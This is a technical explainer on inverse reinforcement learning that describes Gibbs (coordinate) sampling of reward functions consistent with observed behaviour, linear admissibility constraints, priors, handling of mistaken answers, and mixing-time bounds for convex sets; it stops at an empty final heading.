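# Gibbs sampling over admissible reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

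## Why observed behaviour leaves many reward functions possible

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person, animal or machine wants from how it acts. The observer looks for a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number for how much the agent values it. More than one reward function almost always fits the observed behaviour. In Gibbs sampling over admissible reward functions, a computer therefore draws many that fit, usually by changing one component of the reward at a time, and the researcher treats the whole collection as an estimate of what the agent might want.

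### The decision process

IRL normally works inside a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. Suppose a person steers a household robot by remote control to carry a full cup from the kitchen to the table. The process has four states: kitchen, hallway, spill and delivered. In the kitchen the person chooses between two actions. "Careful" takes the robot to the hallway and, one step later, to the table. "Rush" takes it straight to the table with probability 0.8 and ends in a spill with probability 0.2, after which the robot needs one more step to mop up and deliver. These figures are transition probabilities, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action in every state.

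The reward here is linear in two measurable features. The first is 1 while the cup has not arrived and 0 afterwards; the second is 1 when there is a spill on the floor. So φ(s) is (1, 0) in the kitchen and the hallway, (1, 1) at a spill and (0, 0) once the robot has delivered, and the reward is

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s).

The observer does not know the feature weights w₁ and w₂, which measure how the person feels about a step of waiting and about a spill, respectively. We assume both weights lie between −10 and 10.

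Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted reward of taking it now and following the policy from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and V^π(s′) is the expected discounted total from s′ onwards. Q* is the same quantity when the policy is the best one available. For the robot in the kitchen,

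Q*(kitchen, careful) = w₁ + γw₁
Q*(kitchen, rush) = w₁ + 0.2γ(w₁ + w₂).

Being careful is at least as good as rushing exactly when w₂ ≤ 4w₁. So if the penalty for each step of waiting is 1, the penalty for a spill must be at least 4.

### One choice, many weights

Now the person chooses careful. The weights (−1, −5), (−1, −10) and (0, −1) all fit that choice. So do the weights (1, 0), which describe someone who enjoys waiting and doesn't care about spills. The weights (0, 0) fit any behaviour, because they make every action tie. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the all-zero reward as its example of why IRL is ill-posed, meaning that the problem has no unique solution. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that when each state has its own reward, any constant reward also fits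 any behaviour.

More data help up to a point, but they still leave many reward functions possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) extends the point to the usual models of imperfect behaviour, where an observer who knows the person's policy exactly still faces a set of equally plausible rewards. Some changes to a reward, such as multiplying it by a positive number, never alter what the person does, so no amount of watching in the same environment can detect them.

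This ambiguity matters when the robot's errand or kitchen changes. Suppose someone fits the cup with a lid, which halves the chance of a spill to 0.1. Careful is now best only when w₂ ≤ 9w₁. A person with weights (−1, −10) would still go carefully, but a person with weights (−1, −5) would rush, and the earlier observation is consistent with both. Lazzati and Metelli's problem centres on this situation, in which rewards that favour the same policy in the old environment favour different policies in a new one.

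### Choosing one reward, keeping the set, or weighting it

The oldest response to this ambiguity is to add a criterion that selects a single reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the ambiguity "degeneracy" and proposed choosing the reward that gives the observed policy the largest margin over other policies, which linear programming can find efficiently. Zhu and colleagues implement a current version that maximises this margin and adds a penalty favouring rewards that are zero in most states. On a 16 × 16 grid, their method took 1.65 seconds and recovered a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one. The best policy under the recovered reward matched the true best policy in 94 per cent of states.

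That is a good result for so little effort, but the criterion comes from the researcher, not the person. For the robot, the margin criterion alone selects w = (10, −10), which describes someone who loves delay as much as they hate spills. If positive weights are ruled out, it selects (0, −10), which describes someone who does not care about time. The sparsity penalty can also fail. Zhu and colleagues prove that above a critical penalty weight, the all-zero reward becomes an optimal answer.

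Another response is to keep every reward that fits. These rewards form the admissible reward set, which much of the literature calls the feasible set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as the entire set of objectives the expert may be optimising, and also defines a version for an expert who falls short of the optimum by an amount within known limits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) forms the set from several suboptimal demonstrations and shows that it shrinks monotonically. But the robot still has to act, and the set does not rank its members. One can choose the policy that minimises the worst-case loss over the admissible rewards, but Lazzati and Metelli argue that this tends to be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. This approach also needs bounds on the reward, such as the −10 and 10 above. Without them, one could scale up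 any unfavourable reward indefinitely, and the worst-case loss would be infinite for every policy.

The third option is to put a probability distribution over the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this with a four-state process in which the observed action at one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any of the three could explain the behaviour, and Ramachandran and Amir see no reason to commit to one. Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, agree that an algorithm should characterise the space of solutions, but they use a different search method because they consider posterior sampling too computationally demanding. A distribution supports averages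 and probabilities, which a set of rewards does not, but it requires more assumptions.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

Those assumptions enter through Bayes' rule. Write O for the observed behaviour. The posterior, the distribution over rewards after the observer has combined prior beliefs with the observations, is

P(R | O) = P(O | R) P(R) / ∫ P(O | R′) P(R′) dR′.

P(R) is the prior, and P(O | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward R would behave as observed. In its strictest form, the likelihood is 1 if R makes every observed choice optimal and 0 otherwise, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the admissible set. A less strict form assumes a softmax demonstrator, who chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)) and so favours better actions but sometimes makes errors. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, a person with weights (−1, −10) goes carefully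 about 75 per cent of the time. A person with weights (−1, −4), for whom the two actions tie, does so half the time.

The prior is the more awkward ingredient. For an observer with no information, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution over a box, with every reward between a fixed minimum and maximum equally likely, or else a constant density over all rewards with no bounds. Lazzati and Metelli object to both. The constant density fails because the admissible set is unbounded and the integral diverges. The box works mathematically but carries a hidden preference: it gives each policy a probability equal to the share of the box in which that policy is optimal, and those shares generally differ. (In the robot example they happen to be equal, because there are only two policies and the line between them passes through the centre of the square.)

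The choice of prior can change the posterior greatly, and with only two weights the effect can be calculated exactly. Suppose we use the strict likelihood, observe the careful choice, and want the probability that the person would rather rush once the cup has a lid. If both weights are uniform between −10 and 10, that probability is about 3 per cent. If we exclude positive weights, on the reasonable ground that nobody enjoys spills or waiting, it is 56 per cent. The observation is the same in both cases. A perfect sampler would reproduce either figure, so the sampler accuracy discussed in later sections is not evidence that the prior is right.

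Exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of reward weights grows, because the integral in the denominator covers every possible reward. With 20 trial values for each weight, two weights require 400 evaluations and ten require about 10 trillion. A 16 × 16 grid with a separate reward for each square has 256 weights, and the number of evaluations has more than 300 digits. Under the softmax model, each evaluation also requires solving the decision process again to find Q*. Choosing trial points at random avoids testing every combination, but in many dimensions the rewards that fit well can occupy such a small fraction of the box that nearly all the points miss them.

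### Sampling without the integral

Markov chain Monte Carlo samples from the posterior without computing its normalising constant, an integral that Ramachandran and Amir note is hard to compute. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each point depends only on the one before. If the moves are designed correctly, the chain visits each region of reward space in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run, and the visited points serve as a sample. Designing the moves requires only the ratio of the posterior at two points, and the integral cancels because it is the same in both.

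The Metropolis-Hastings step is the general-purpose move. From the current reward R, propose a new one R′ by some random rule q(R′ | R), and accept it with probability

min{1, [P(R′ | O) q(R | R′)] / [P(R | O) q(R′ | R)]}.

If the sampler rejects the proposal, the chain stays at R and counts R again. When the proposal rule is symmetric, meaning that R′ is as likely to be proposed from R as R is from R′, the q terms cancel. The sampler then always accepts a move to a more probable reward and sometimes accepts a move to a less probable one. Under the uniform prior and the softmax figures above, it accepts a proposed move from (−1, −10) to (−1, −4) with probability 0.50/0.75, or 2/3.

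This rule leaves the target distribution unchanged. In the symmetric case, the probability of being at R and moving to R′ is q times the smaller of the two posterior values, and so is the probability of the reverse move. The flows between any two points are therefore equal in both directions, so once the chain's distribution matches the posterior, it stays the same.

A Gibbs step avoids rejection. It holds all the components of the reward fixed except one and redraws that one from its full conditional, the distribution it has given the others:

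wᵢ′ ~ P(wᵢ | all other weights, O).

Under the strict likelihood and the uniform prior, a Gibbs sampler might start at (−1, −5). With w₁ held at −1, the admissible values of w₂ run from −10 to −4, all equally likely. If the draw is −7, w₂ is held there and w₁ can be anything from −1.75 to 10. If the next draw is 3, w₂ may then take any value in its range, and the cycle continues. Each update is a Metropolis-Hastings step that proposes from the full conditional, so its acceptance probability is always 1. Each such update requires drawing from the full conditional, which is easy here because it is uniform on an interval with known ends. Where the full conditional has no convenient form, programmers often use an ordinary Metropolis-Hastings step for that component instead.

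Whichever step one uses, the chain has to start somewhere, and its early points reflect the start more than the posterior. The usual remedy is burn-in: discard the first B of T draws and average over the remainder, so that the estimate of any quantity f is

(1 / (T − B)) Σ f(R⁽ᵗ⁾), for t from B + 1 to T.

How large B should be depends on the mixing time, the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within a stated distance ε of its target:

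t_mix(ε) = min{t : ‖Pₜ − P(· | O)‖ ≤ ε}.

Pₜ is the distribution of the chain after t steps, and the distance is usually total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. A chain mixes rapidly when the number of steps it needs to get close to its target distribution is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. Ramachandran and Amir note that proofs of rapid mixing are rare. Without such a proof, a practitioner can look for signs that a chain has not converged but cannot be certain that it has.

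### Two meanings of "Gibbs"

The name causes some confusion because two different things are named after the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs. Gibbs sampling, which Stuart and Donald Geman proposed, redraws one component at a time. A Gibbs distribution assigns probabilities proportional to the exponential of a score. The softmax demonstrator follows a Gibbs distribution over actions, whatever algorithm the observer uses. A Gibbs sampler can also run on a flat distribution with no exponential in it, as in the robot example.

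A reader searching for this topic will probably come across *Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback*, a paper that Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) later renamed *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. The paper is about training language models on people's comparisons between responses. Its "Gibbs policy" gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the original model times exp(r/η), where r is the response's reward and η controls how far the trained model may drift from the original. Each sample from this policy is a piece of text. The framework's basic method estimates the reward by maximum likelihood, which produces a single best-fitting function, not a sample of the functions that fit.

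Sampling over admissible rewards combines Bayesian IRL with older mathematics on drawing random points from constrained regions, and it too has no founding paper of its own. Ramachandran and Amir made the connection explicit by adapting their sampler, PolicyWalk, from an existing algorithm called GridWalk and taking their mixing bound from work David Applegate and Ravi Kannan published in 1993. Later samplers, such as the one in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), build on the Bayesian side. The geometric side applies most directly when the likelihood is strict, because the requirement that observed behaviour be optimal can then be written as linear inequalities on the reward, such as w₂ ≤ 4w₁ in the robot example.

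## Sampling rewards that satisfy every constraint

With the strict likelihood and a uniform prior, sampling from the posterior means drawing points uniformly from the admissible set. This is practical because the set often has flat sides, and an observer who knows the decision process can list them all before sampling starts.

### An optimal policy gives linear inequalities

Suppose the observer knows the person's whole policy π, meaning the action they would choose in every state. Collect the rewards of all the states in a vector R, and let P_a be the matrix with the transition probability T(s, a, s′) in row s and column s′. P_π is the matching matrix for the policy, with each row taken from the action that π chooses in that state. The values of the states under π satisfy

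V = R + γP_πV, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R.

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. Now consider a person who departs from π for one step, takes action a, and then returns to π. The reward for the current state is the same either way, so the departure matters only through the expected value of the next state, which is P_aV where it would have been P_πV. If no such departure helps in any state, π is optimal, and if one does help, π is not. The condition for optimality is therefore P_πV ≥ P_aV in every state, and substituting for V gives

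(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

This is Ng and Russell's inequality, from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The coefficients of R come from the transition probabilities and the discount factor, which the observer knows, so each pair of a state and an alternative action gives one linear inequality on R. The optimal values Q* are not linear in the reward because they involve a maximum over policies, but the inequality avoids this maximum by using only the values of the observed policy. When the reward is linear in features, with R(s) = w·φ(s), the inequalities are also linear in the weights w.

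Under the household robot's careful policy, the hallway has value w₁, the spill has value w₁ + w₂ and the delivered state has value 0. The robot has a choice only in the kitchen, where the inequality is w₁ ≥ 0.2(w₁ + w₂). This simplifies to w₂ ≤ 4w₁, the condition found earlier by comparing Q-values.

The derivation needs the whole policy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) also treats an observer who has seen only a trajectory. A reward then fits if it makes at least one complete policy that agrees with the observed choices optimal. Each way of filling in the missing choices has its own flat-sided region of rewards, but the regions together may not form a convex set, so a straight line between two rewards that fit can pass through rewards that don't. For example, a person turns left at a junction, where left leads to a choice between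 a bakery and a café and right leads to a bank. The rewards (2, −2, 1) for bakery, café and bank explain the turn, and so do (−2, 2, 1). Halfway between them is (0, 0, 1), under which the person should have turned right. A sampler that moves along straight lines can therefore go wrong on partial observations if it assumes that each line crosses the set in one unbroken piece.

### Half-spaces from answers

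An answer to a question gives a constraint more directly. If a person says that option A is at least as good as option B, and their reward is linear in the features, then w·φ(A) ≥ w·φ(B), or

w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0.

The weights that satisfy this lie on one side of a plane through the origin, a region called a half-space. When A and B are courses of action rather than single outcomes, φ is the total discounted features along each. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) also allows inequalities of the form c·w ≥ b, which an observer might learn from seeing that some policy earns more than a given amount. A non-zero b shifts the plane away from the origin.

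### Why the weights need a scale

Answers of the first kind, like Ng and Russell's inequality, have zero on the right-hand side, so they leave the admissible set unbounded. When a sampler tries to draw a weight between its limits, one of those limits may therefore not exist.

Watching the person in new environments will not reveal the scale of their reward. Amin and Singh prove that rescaling a reward, or adding the same constant to every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every possible environment. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) always have the same optimal policies. We therefore have to set the scale by convention, such as with the box used for the robot. Bounding the reward of each state adds two more linear inequalities per state and turns the set of admissible rewards into a convex polytope, a bounded region with flat sides.

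The all-zero reward stays in the set but hardly affects sampling, because a uniform draw from a polytope with a nonempty interior has probability zero of hitting any single point.

Another convention, used in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, requires the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. This fixes their scale, but it also prevents a sampler that changes one reward at a time from moving. At (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), for example, holding the last two rewards fixed forces the first to be 0.2, so its full conditional is a single value. The same is true of the other two. The sampler can instead raise one reward and lower another by the same amount, or sample all the rewards but one and compute the last as one minus their sum.

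The R function *xsample()* (Van den Meersche, Soetaert and Van Oevelen, 2009) handles any set of linear equations this way. It writes every solution as x₀ + Zq, where x₀ is one known solution and the columns of Z span the directions that keep the equations true. It then samples q, which has no equations to satisfy. Because the columns of Z are perpendicular and of unit length, sampling q uniformly also samples the solutions uniformly. In the paper's example, a mink's diet consists of seven foods whose shares must sum to one and reproduce two isotope measurements, which leaves four free directions. A person's answer that two options are equally good is also an equation, so it needs the same treatment.

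### One coordinate at a time

Write all the constraints, including the box, as aⱼ·w ≤ bⱼ, for j from 1 to m. The sampler then runs as follows.

1. Find a point inside the set. A linear program can look for the centre of the largest ball that fits, by maximising t subject to aⱼ·w + t‖aⱼ‖ ≤ bⱼ for every j. If the largest t is positive, the centre is an interior point. If it is zero, the set is flat and needs the change of variables described above; if it is negative, no weights satisfy all the constraints.
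2. Pick a coordinate i, at random or in turn.
3. Hold the other weights fixed. Constraint j becomes aⱼᵢwᵢ ≤ bⱼ − Σ aⱼₗwₗ, where the sum runs over the other weights. Dividing by aⱼᵢ gives an upper limit on wᵢ if aⱼᵢ is positive and a lower limit if it is negative. If aⱼᵢ is zero, the constraint does not restrict wᵢ. Let L be the largest of the lower limits and U the smallest of the upper ones.
4. Draw wᵢ uniformly between L and U, record the point and go back to step 2.

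This step keeps the distribution uniform. Suppose the current point is uniformly distributed over the polytope. Because the polytope is convex, the line on which only wᵢ varies meets it in a single interval, from L to U. The density is constant along that interval, so wᵢ given the other weights is uniform between L and U. The step keeps the other weights and redraws wᵢ from this conditional distribution. The joint distribution is the distribution of the other weights times the conditional distribution of wᵢ, and the step changes neither. From an interior point, repeated steps of this kind can eventually reach every other part of the interior, though this argument does not bound how long that takes.

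Each step takes little computation if the program stores the slack bⱼ − aⱼ·w of every constraint. Finding L and U then takes about one division per constraint, and updating the slacks takes another pass through the list. On a grid like the one Zhu and colleagues used, with 256 squares and five actions, the policy gives 1,024 inequalities and the box gives 512. Redrawing one weight takes around 1,500 divisions, and redrawing all 256 takes around 400,000, which a computer can do in well under a second. The sampler never has to solve the decision process again, because the matrix inverse in Ng and Russell's inequality depends only on the policy and the transition probabilities.

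The *xsample()* function includes this method as its "coordinates directions algorithm", which Van den Meersche and colleagues trace to a 1984 paper by Smith. In MATLAB, *Uniform distribution over a convex polytope* (Benham, 2026) provides a Gibbs sampler for any region of the form Ax < b. The starting point needs care because samplers that move along straight lines can get stuck there. Van den Meersche and colleagues saw this happen in high-dimensional problems and suspected that the routine that supplied the starting point had placed it in a corner, where the available line can have length zero.

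### A two-weight example

Let w₁ be the value a person places on having a pan washed and w₂ the value of having a shirt ironed, with both weights between 0 and 1. The person would rather have one clean pan than one ironed shirt, but would rather have two ironed shirts than one clean pan. The answers give w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0 and 2w₂ − w₁ ≥ 0, or

w₂ ≤ w₁ ≤ 2w₂.

Within the box, the admissible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). The linear program in step 1 returns roughly (0.84, 0.60), which we round to (0.8, 0.6) as the starting point. With w₂ held at 0.6, the answers restrict w₁ to between 0.6 and 1.2, and the box lowers the upper limit to 1, so the sampler redraws w₁ on [0.6, 1]. If it draws 0.7, the sampler next draws w₂ uniformly from [0.35, 0.7], the range admissible for that w₁.

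A chain started at (0, 0) would never leave the all-zero reward, because holding either weight at zero forces the other to be zero.

The triangle is simple enough that a run can be checked against exact answers. Its mean is the average of its three corners, (2/3, 1/2). A quarter of the draws should have w₁ below 0.5, because that part of the triangle is a copy of the whole with sides half as long. The ratio w₂/w₁ should be spread evenly between 1/2 and 1. With 10,000 independent draws, the average of w₁ would typically miss 2/3 by about 0.002. The sampler's successive draws resemble each other, so the actual error will be larger, but an average of 0.60 after 10,000 steps would point to a bug. A histogram of w₁ should not be flat, because small values of w₁ leave less room for w₂ and so come up less often.

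The ratio also shows that the scale convention is part of the prior. Under the box, the probability that a shirt is worth less than three quarters of a pan is one half. If the weights must instead sum to one and are uniform on the remaining segment, the same two answers make that probability about 57 per cent.

### A Gaussian prior

An observer may have reason to think moderate weights are more likely than extreme ones. If the prior for wᵢ is Gaussian with mean mᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, independently of the other weights, steps 1 to 3 stay the same. In step 4, the sampler draws from that Gaussian truncated to [L, U]. It can do this by drawing u uniformly between F((L − mᵢ)/σᵢ) and F((U − mᵢ)/σᵢ), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and setting wᵢ = mᵢ + σᵢF⁻¹(u). In the example, a prior for w₁ with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 lowers the average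 draw on [0.6, 1] from 0.80 to 0.72.

If the prior correlates the weights, let Q be the inverse of its covariance matrix. The Gaussian to cut off then has variance 1/Qᵢᵢ and mean

mᵢ − Σ Qᵢₗ(wₗ − mₗ)/Qᵢᵢ,

where the sum again runs over the other weights. With a Gaussian prior the box becomes optional, because the prior already gives very large weights almost no probability.

### Too many constraints to list

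Some admissible sets are defined by too many inequalities to list. Huang and colleagues describe an expert by μ_E, the expected discounted total of each feature under the expert's policy. They keep every w with entries between −1 and 1 that satisfies w·μ_E ≥ w·μ − ε for the totals μ of every possible policy, where ε is how far the expert may fall short of the best policy. There are infinitely many policies, but testing a particular w requires only the best policy under w. If that policy beats the expert by at most ε, w satisfies every inequality; otherwise, the comparison gives an inequality that w violates. Computer scientists call such a test a separation oracle. If the set is convex, a coordinate sampler can use the test to find L and U by repeated halving, although each halving requires solving the decision process once.

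In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) build on this test for settings such as hospitals, where a researcher has records of past decisions but cannot try new ones. They call a reward admissible if the policy it leads to is consistent with past practice and can be evaluated from the existing records.

For consistency, let μ_b be the average feature totals in the records and μ the totals of the policy that is best under w. For ε below 1, the requirement is

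w·μ_b/(1 + ε) ≤ w·μ ≤ w·μ_b/(1 − ε).

This is looser than requiring optimality, since the new policy may do somewhat better or worse than the clinicians. Such a band makes sense only when the total reward is positive, which Huang and colleagues require for their own proportional version.

To evaluate a new policy, Prasad and colleagues estimate μ by importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have done. They then compute a lower confidence bound on the policy's value and require it to be at least (1 − Δ) times the estimate. This is the requirement as their text explains it, and it fits their finding that a smaller Δ admits fewer rewards. The displayed formula and the pseudocode reverse the inequality, so an implementation should follow the text.

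To test a candidate w, their algorithm trains a policy on it, estimates that policy's feature totals and checks both requirements. On three simulated tasks (driving a car up a hill, swinging up a jointed arm and treating HIV patients), they generated 1,000 trajectories from an imperfect expert, tested a range of candidate weights on three features and kept those that passed. These clustered near the true rewards, typically with positive weights on reaching the goal. Admissible rewards can still differ widely. When the thresholds were tight enough that only three candidates passed in Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task, two put most of their weight on reaching the goal and the third mainly penalised velocity, perhaps because the car has to reverse before it can climb.

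The medical data came from 6,883 intensive-care admissions of mechanically ventilated patients in the MIMIC III database. The reward combined penalties for more than 48 hours of ventilation, for reinserting a breathing tube, and for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. Admitted weights clustered where the penalty for abnormal vital signs was large, which favours keeping patients on the ventilator longer. Prasad and colleagues read this as a possible sign of bias in the clinicians' habits.

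They also searched for the admissible reward nearest to one a designer might propose. The search started from a reward that penalised only long ventilation and moved to weights of 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05. The effective sample size, roughly the number of equally informative patient records behind the estimate, rose from 2.0 to 13.3. It increased for all four starting points they tried, but an effective sample size of 13 is still very small for judging a treatment policy.

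Prasad and colleagues define an admissible set, test membership in it and search it for a nearby reward, but they do not sample from it. They note that with approximate policies and estimated totals the accepted rewards need not form a convex set, so the accepted values of a single coordinate may not form one interval. A sampler could instead propose random moves and accept those that pass the test, training a policy for each proposal. One iteration of their search, which includes such training, took about 42 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 proposals would take nearly five days.

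Draws from the set would show which rewards a designer could defend with the available data, but they would not be a posterior over what the clinicians want. Whether a policy can be evaluated depends on which treatments the hospital recorded, and the best treatment by a clinician's real priorities may well be one that nobody has tried.

### What one wrong answer does

Hard constraints work only if every stated preference is correct. A single answer that contradicts the person's true weights produces an inequality that excludes those weights from the set. If someone answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time, independently on each question, the chance of 20 correct answers is 36 per cent. In the other 64 per cent of cases, the sampler explores a set that doesn't contain the true weights.

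Suppose the person in the pans and shirts example has true weights (0.8, 0.6). The next question is a choice between two clean pans and three ironed shirts. The shirts are worth 1.8 to this person and the pans 1.6, but they misread the question and choose the pans. This adds the constraint 3w₂ ≤ 2w₁, which removes two thirds of the triangle, including the true weights. The sampler runs as smoothly as before, and its draws of w₂/w₁ now fall between 1/2 and 2/3, a third of the earlier range, so the output can't be distinguished from real learning.

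Later correct answers cannot bring back the rewards that a mistaken answer removed, because constraints only remove rewards. If the person is then offered five pans or seven shirts and correctly picks the shirts, w₂ must be at least 5/7 of w₁. No positive weights satisfy both this constraint and the one from the mistaken answer. Only the all-zero reward is left in the box, and no reward is left if the weights must sum to one. The linear program in step 1 detects this because no ball of positive radius fits in the set, but it cannot identify which answer was wrong.

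Demonstrations can fail in the same way. Zhu and colleagues warn that inconsistent behaviour is likely to make the optimiser return the useless zero reward. Behaviour can be inconsistent even when the demonstrator makes no errors. In their example, a simulated snake chases one piece of food after another, and no single reward fits its whole path even though each stretch is sensible. They therefore split the path where the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each stretch.

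The simplest remedy for ordinary errors is slack, which relaxes each constraint from w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0 to w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ −ε. The set remains a polytope, so the sampler needs no other change. In the example, ε = 0.2 is just enough to keep (0.8, 0.6) after the mistaken answer. But slack can also admit small weights that contradict the answers. The weights (0.05, 0.1) belong to someone who values a shirt twice as highly as a pan, which contradicts both the first answer and the mistaken one, but they pass all three constraints because every difference is tiny. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* fixes the sum of the rewards at one for this reason, so that a given shortfall is comparable across reward functions.

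Choosing ε is harder. Huang and colleagues give an example with two routes: the top one earns 100 under one reward and 70 under another, and the bottom one earns 90 under both. The expert takes the top route. With ε = 25, both rewards are admissible, but with any ε below 20 the second is excluded, so whether it is admissible depends on the researcher's guess about the expert's skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives each demonstrator a separate ε and assumes that each is large enough to keep the target rewards admissible. When the right values are unknown, it suggests starting with loose values and lowering them while monitoring performance on held-out data.

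Its main experiment shows how much well-placed slack can help. On a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, and every ε was 0.1. The method selects a single reward by linear programming, and the shortfall of the truly best policy under that reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a maximum-entropy method, which fits a probability model to the pooled behaviour, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

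The alternative is to replace the strict likelihood with one that allows for errors. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.05, a reward's likelihood is divided by 19 for each answer it contradicts, and no reward in the box has zero likelihood. After the mistaken answer about two pans and three shirts, rewards with w₂/w₁ between 5/7 and 1, a range that includes the true ratio, hold about 7 per cent of the posterior. The correct answer about five pans and seven shirts raises that to 54 per cent. The full conditional of each weight is now piecewise constant instead of uniform, changing only where the reward starts or stops contradicting an answer. A Gibbs sampler can therefore choose a piece in proportion to its probability and draw uniformly within it.

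## How many steps the sampler needs

A coordinate sampler converges to the right distribution in the long run, but any actual run is finite. A few dozen updates are enough to make the sample nearly independent of the starting point on some admissible sets with ten weights, while a million are too few on some sets with only two. The number needed depends mostly on the set's shape and its orientation relative to the coordinate axes.

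### Distance, starting points and bottlenecks

If the total variation distance between the distribution of the sampler's current point and its target distribution is 0.1, no event's probability is off by more than ten percentage points. An observer who should find a 56 per cent chance that the person would rush with the lidded cup could therefore get anything from 46 to 66 per cent.

The number of steps also depends on the starting distribution, which is M-warm if it gives no region more than M times the region's target probability. Suppose the admissible set is a ten-dimensional cube and the sampler starts from a random point in a cube inside it with sides half as long. The inner cube has 1/2¹⁰ of the volume, so M is 1,024. With 256 weights instead of ten, M would be about 10⁷⁷. A sampler that always starts from the same point has no finite M.

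Conductance measures how easily the sampler gets out of a region. Take any region S that holds at most half of the target probability, draw a point from the target within S, and make one move. The probability that the move leaves S is

φ(S) = (1/Q(S)) ∫ P(x, outside S) dQ(x),

where the integral runs over the points x in S and P(x, outside S) is the chance of leaving from x. The conductance Φ of the sampler is the lowest φ(S) over all such regions. For the left half of a square, φ(S) is 1/4, because the sampler picks the horizontal coordinate half the time and then lands in the right half of the square half the time.

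A sampler with high conductance Φ has no region that is hard to leave, so it mixes quickly. *Mixing Time Bounds for the Gibbs Sampler under Isoperimetry* (Goyal, Deligiannidis and Kantas, 2026) gives the standard form of this result, which goes back to Lovász and Simonovits. From an M-warm start, (2/Φ²) log(√M/ε) steps bring the sampler within total variation distance ε of its target. Most proofs about mixing on convex sets therefore try to bound Φ, or a variant that ignores very small regions, from below.

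### Bounds for convex sets

For about fifty years nobody could show that the coordinate sampler mixes in polynomial time on every convex set. Laddha and Vempala (2020), in *Convergence of Gibbs Sampling*, who trace the algorithm to a 1971 paper by Turchin, proved that it does. Suppose the set has n dimensions and contains a ball of radius 1, and let R² be the average squared distance of its points from their mean. From an M-warm start, the sampler is within ε of uniform after

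7·10⁴ · (M²R²n⁹/ε²) · log(2M/ε)

steps. If the ball inside the set has radius r instead, R² becomes R²/r², so the bound grows as n⁹R²/r².

For ten weights with R² = 10, M = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10¹⁸ steps, which would take more than 3,000 years at ten million steps a second. But 44 steps are enough for a cube that fits these values, with sides of 2√3, or about 3.5. The coordinates of a uniform point in a cube are independent, so the draw is exactly uniform once the sampler has redrawn every weight. After 44 steps, each redrawing a randomly chosen weight, the chance that it has missed one is below 0.1.

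The bound proves that the number of steps grows polynomially, but it shouldn't be used to decide when to stop. Doubling the number of weights multiplies n⁹ by 512, whereas the grid search described earlier would have to square its number of trial points. In the 2020 version of the paper, the theorem has a constant of 7·10⁴, but the conductance bound in its proof leads to about 2.6·10⁹, which would raise the figure to about 4·10²² steps. The powers of n, R and M stay the same.

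Narayanan and Srivastava (2020), in *On the mixing time of coordinate Hit-and-Run*, independently found a polynomial bound at the same time. Their bound is of order n⁷R⁴M⁴/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, where the set contains the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ and fits inside a cube R times as wide. Laddha and Vempala's bound is smaller for some long tubes, while Narayanan and Srivastava's is smaller for sets that are nearly cubes.

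Both bounds grow with a power of M, which makes them useless for easy starts such as the small cube above. With 256 weights, M is about 10⁷⁷ and M² is about 10¹⁵⁴. In *Sampling from convex sets with a cold start using multiscale decompositions*, Narayanan, Rajaraman and Srivastava (2022) replaced the power with a logarithm. Their bound is of order n⁹(R/r)² log(M/ε), where r and R are the half-widths of cubes inside and around the set. The natural logarithm of 10⁷⁷ is about 177. They also extend the result to a start from a single point, provided the point isn't extremely close to the boundary. This condition is consistent with Van den Meersche and colleagues' report that their sampler got stuck, apparently in a corner. Goyal and colleagues add that a 2025 paper by Fernandez can be used to lower the power of n further.

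### Sets that no single move connects

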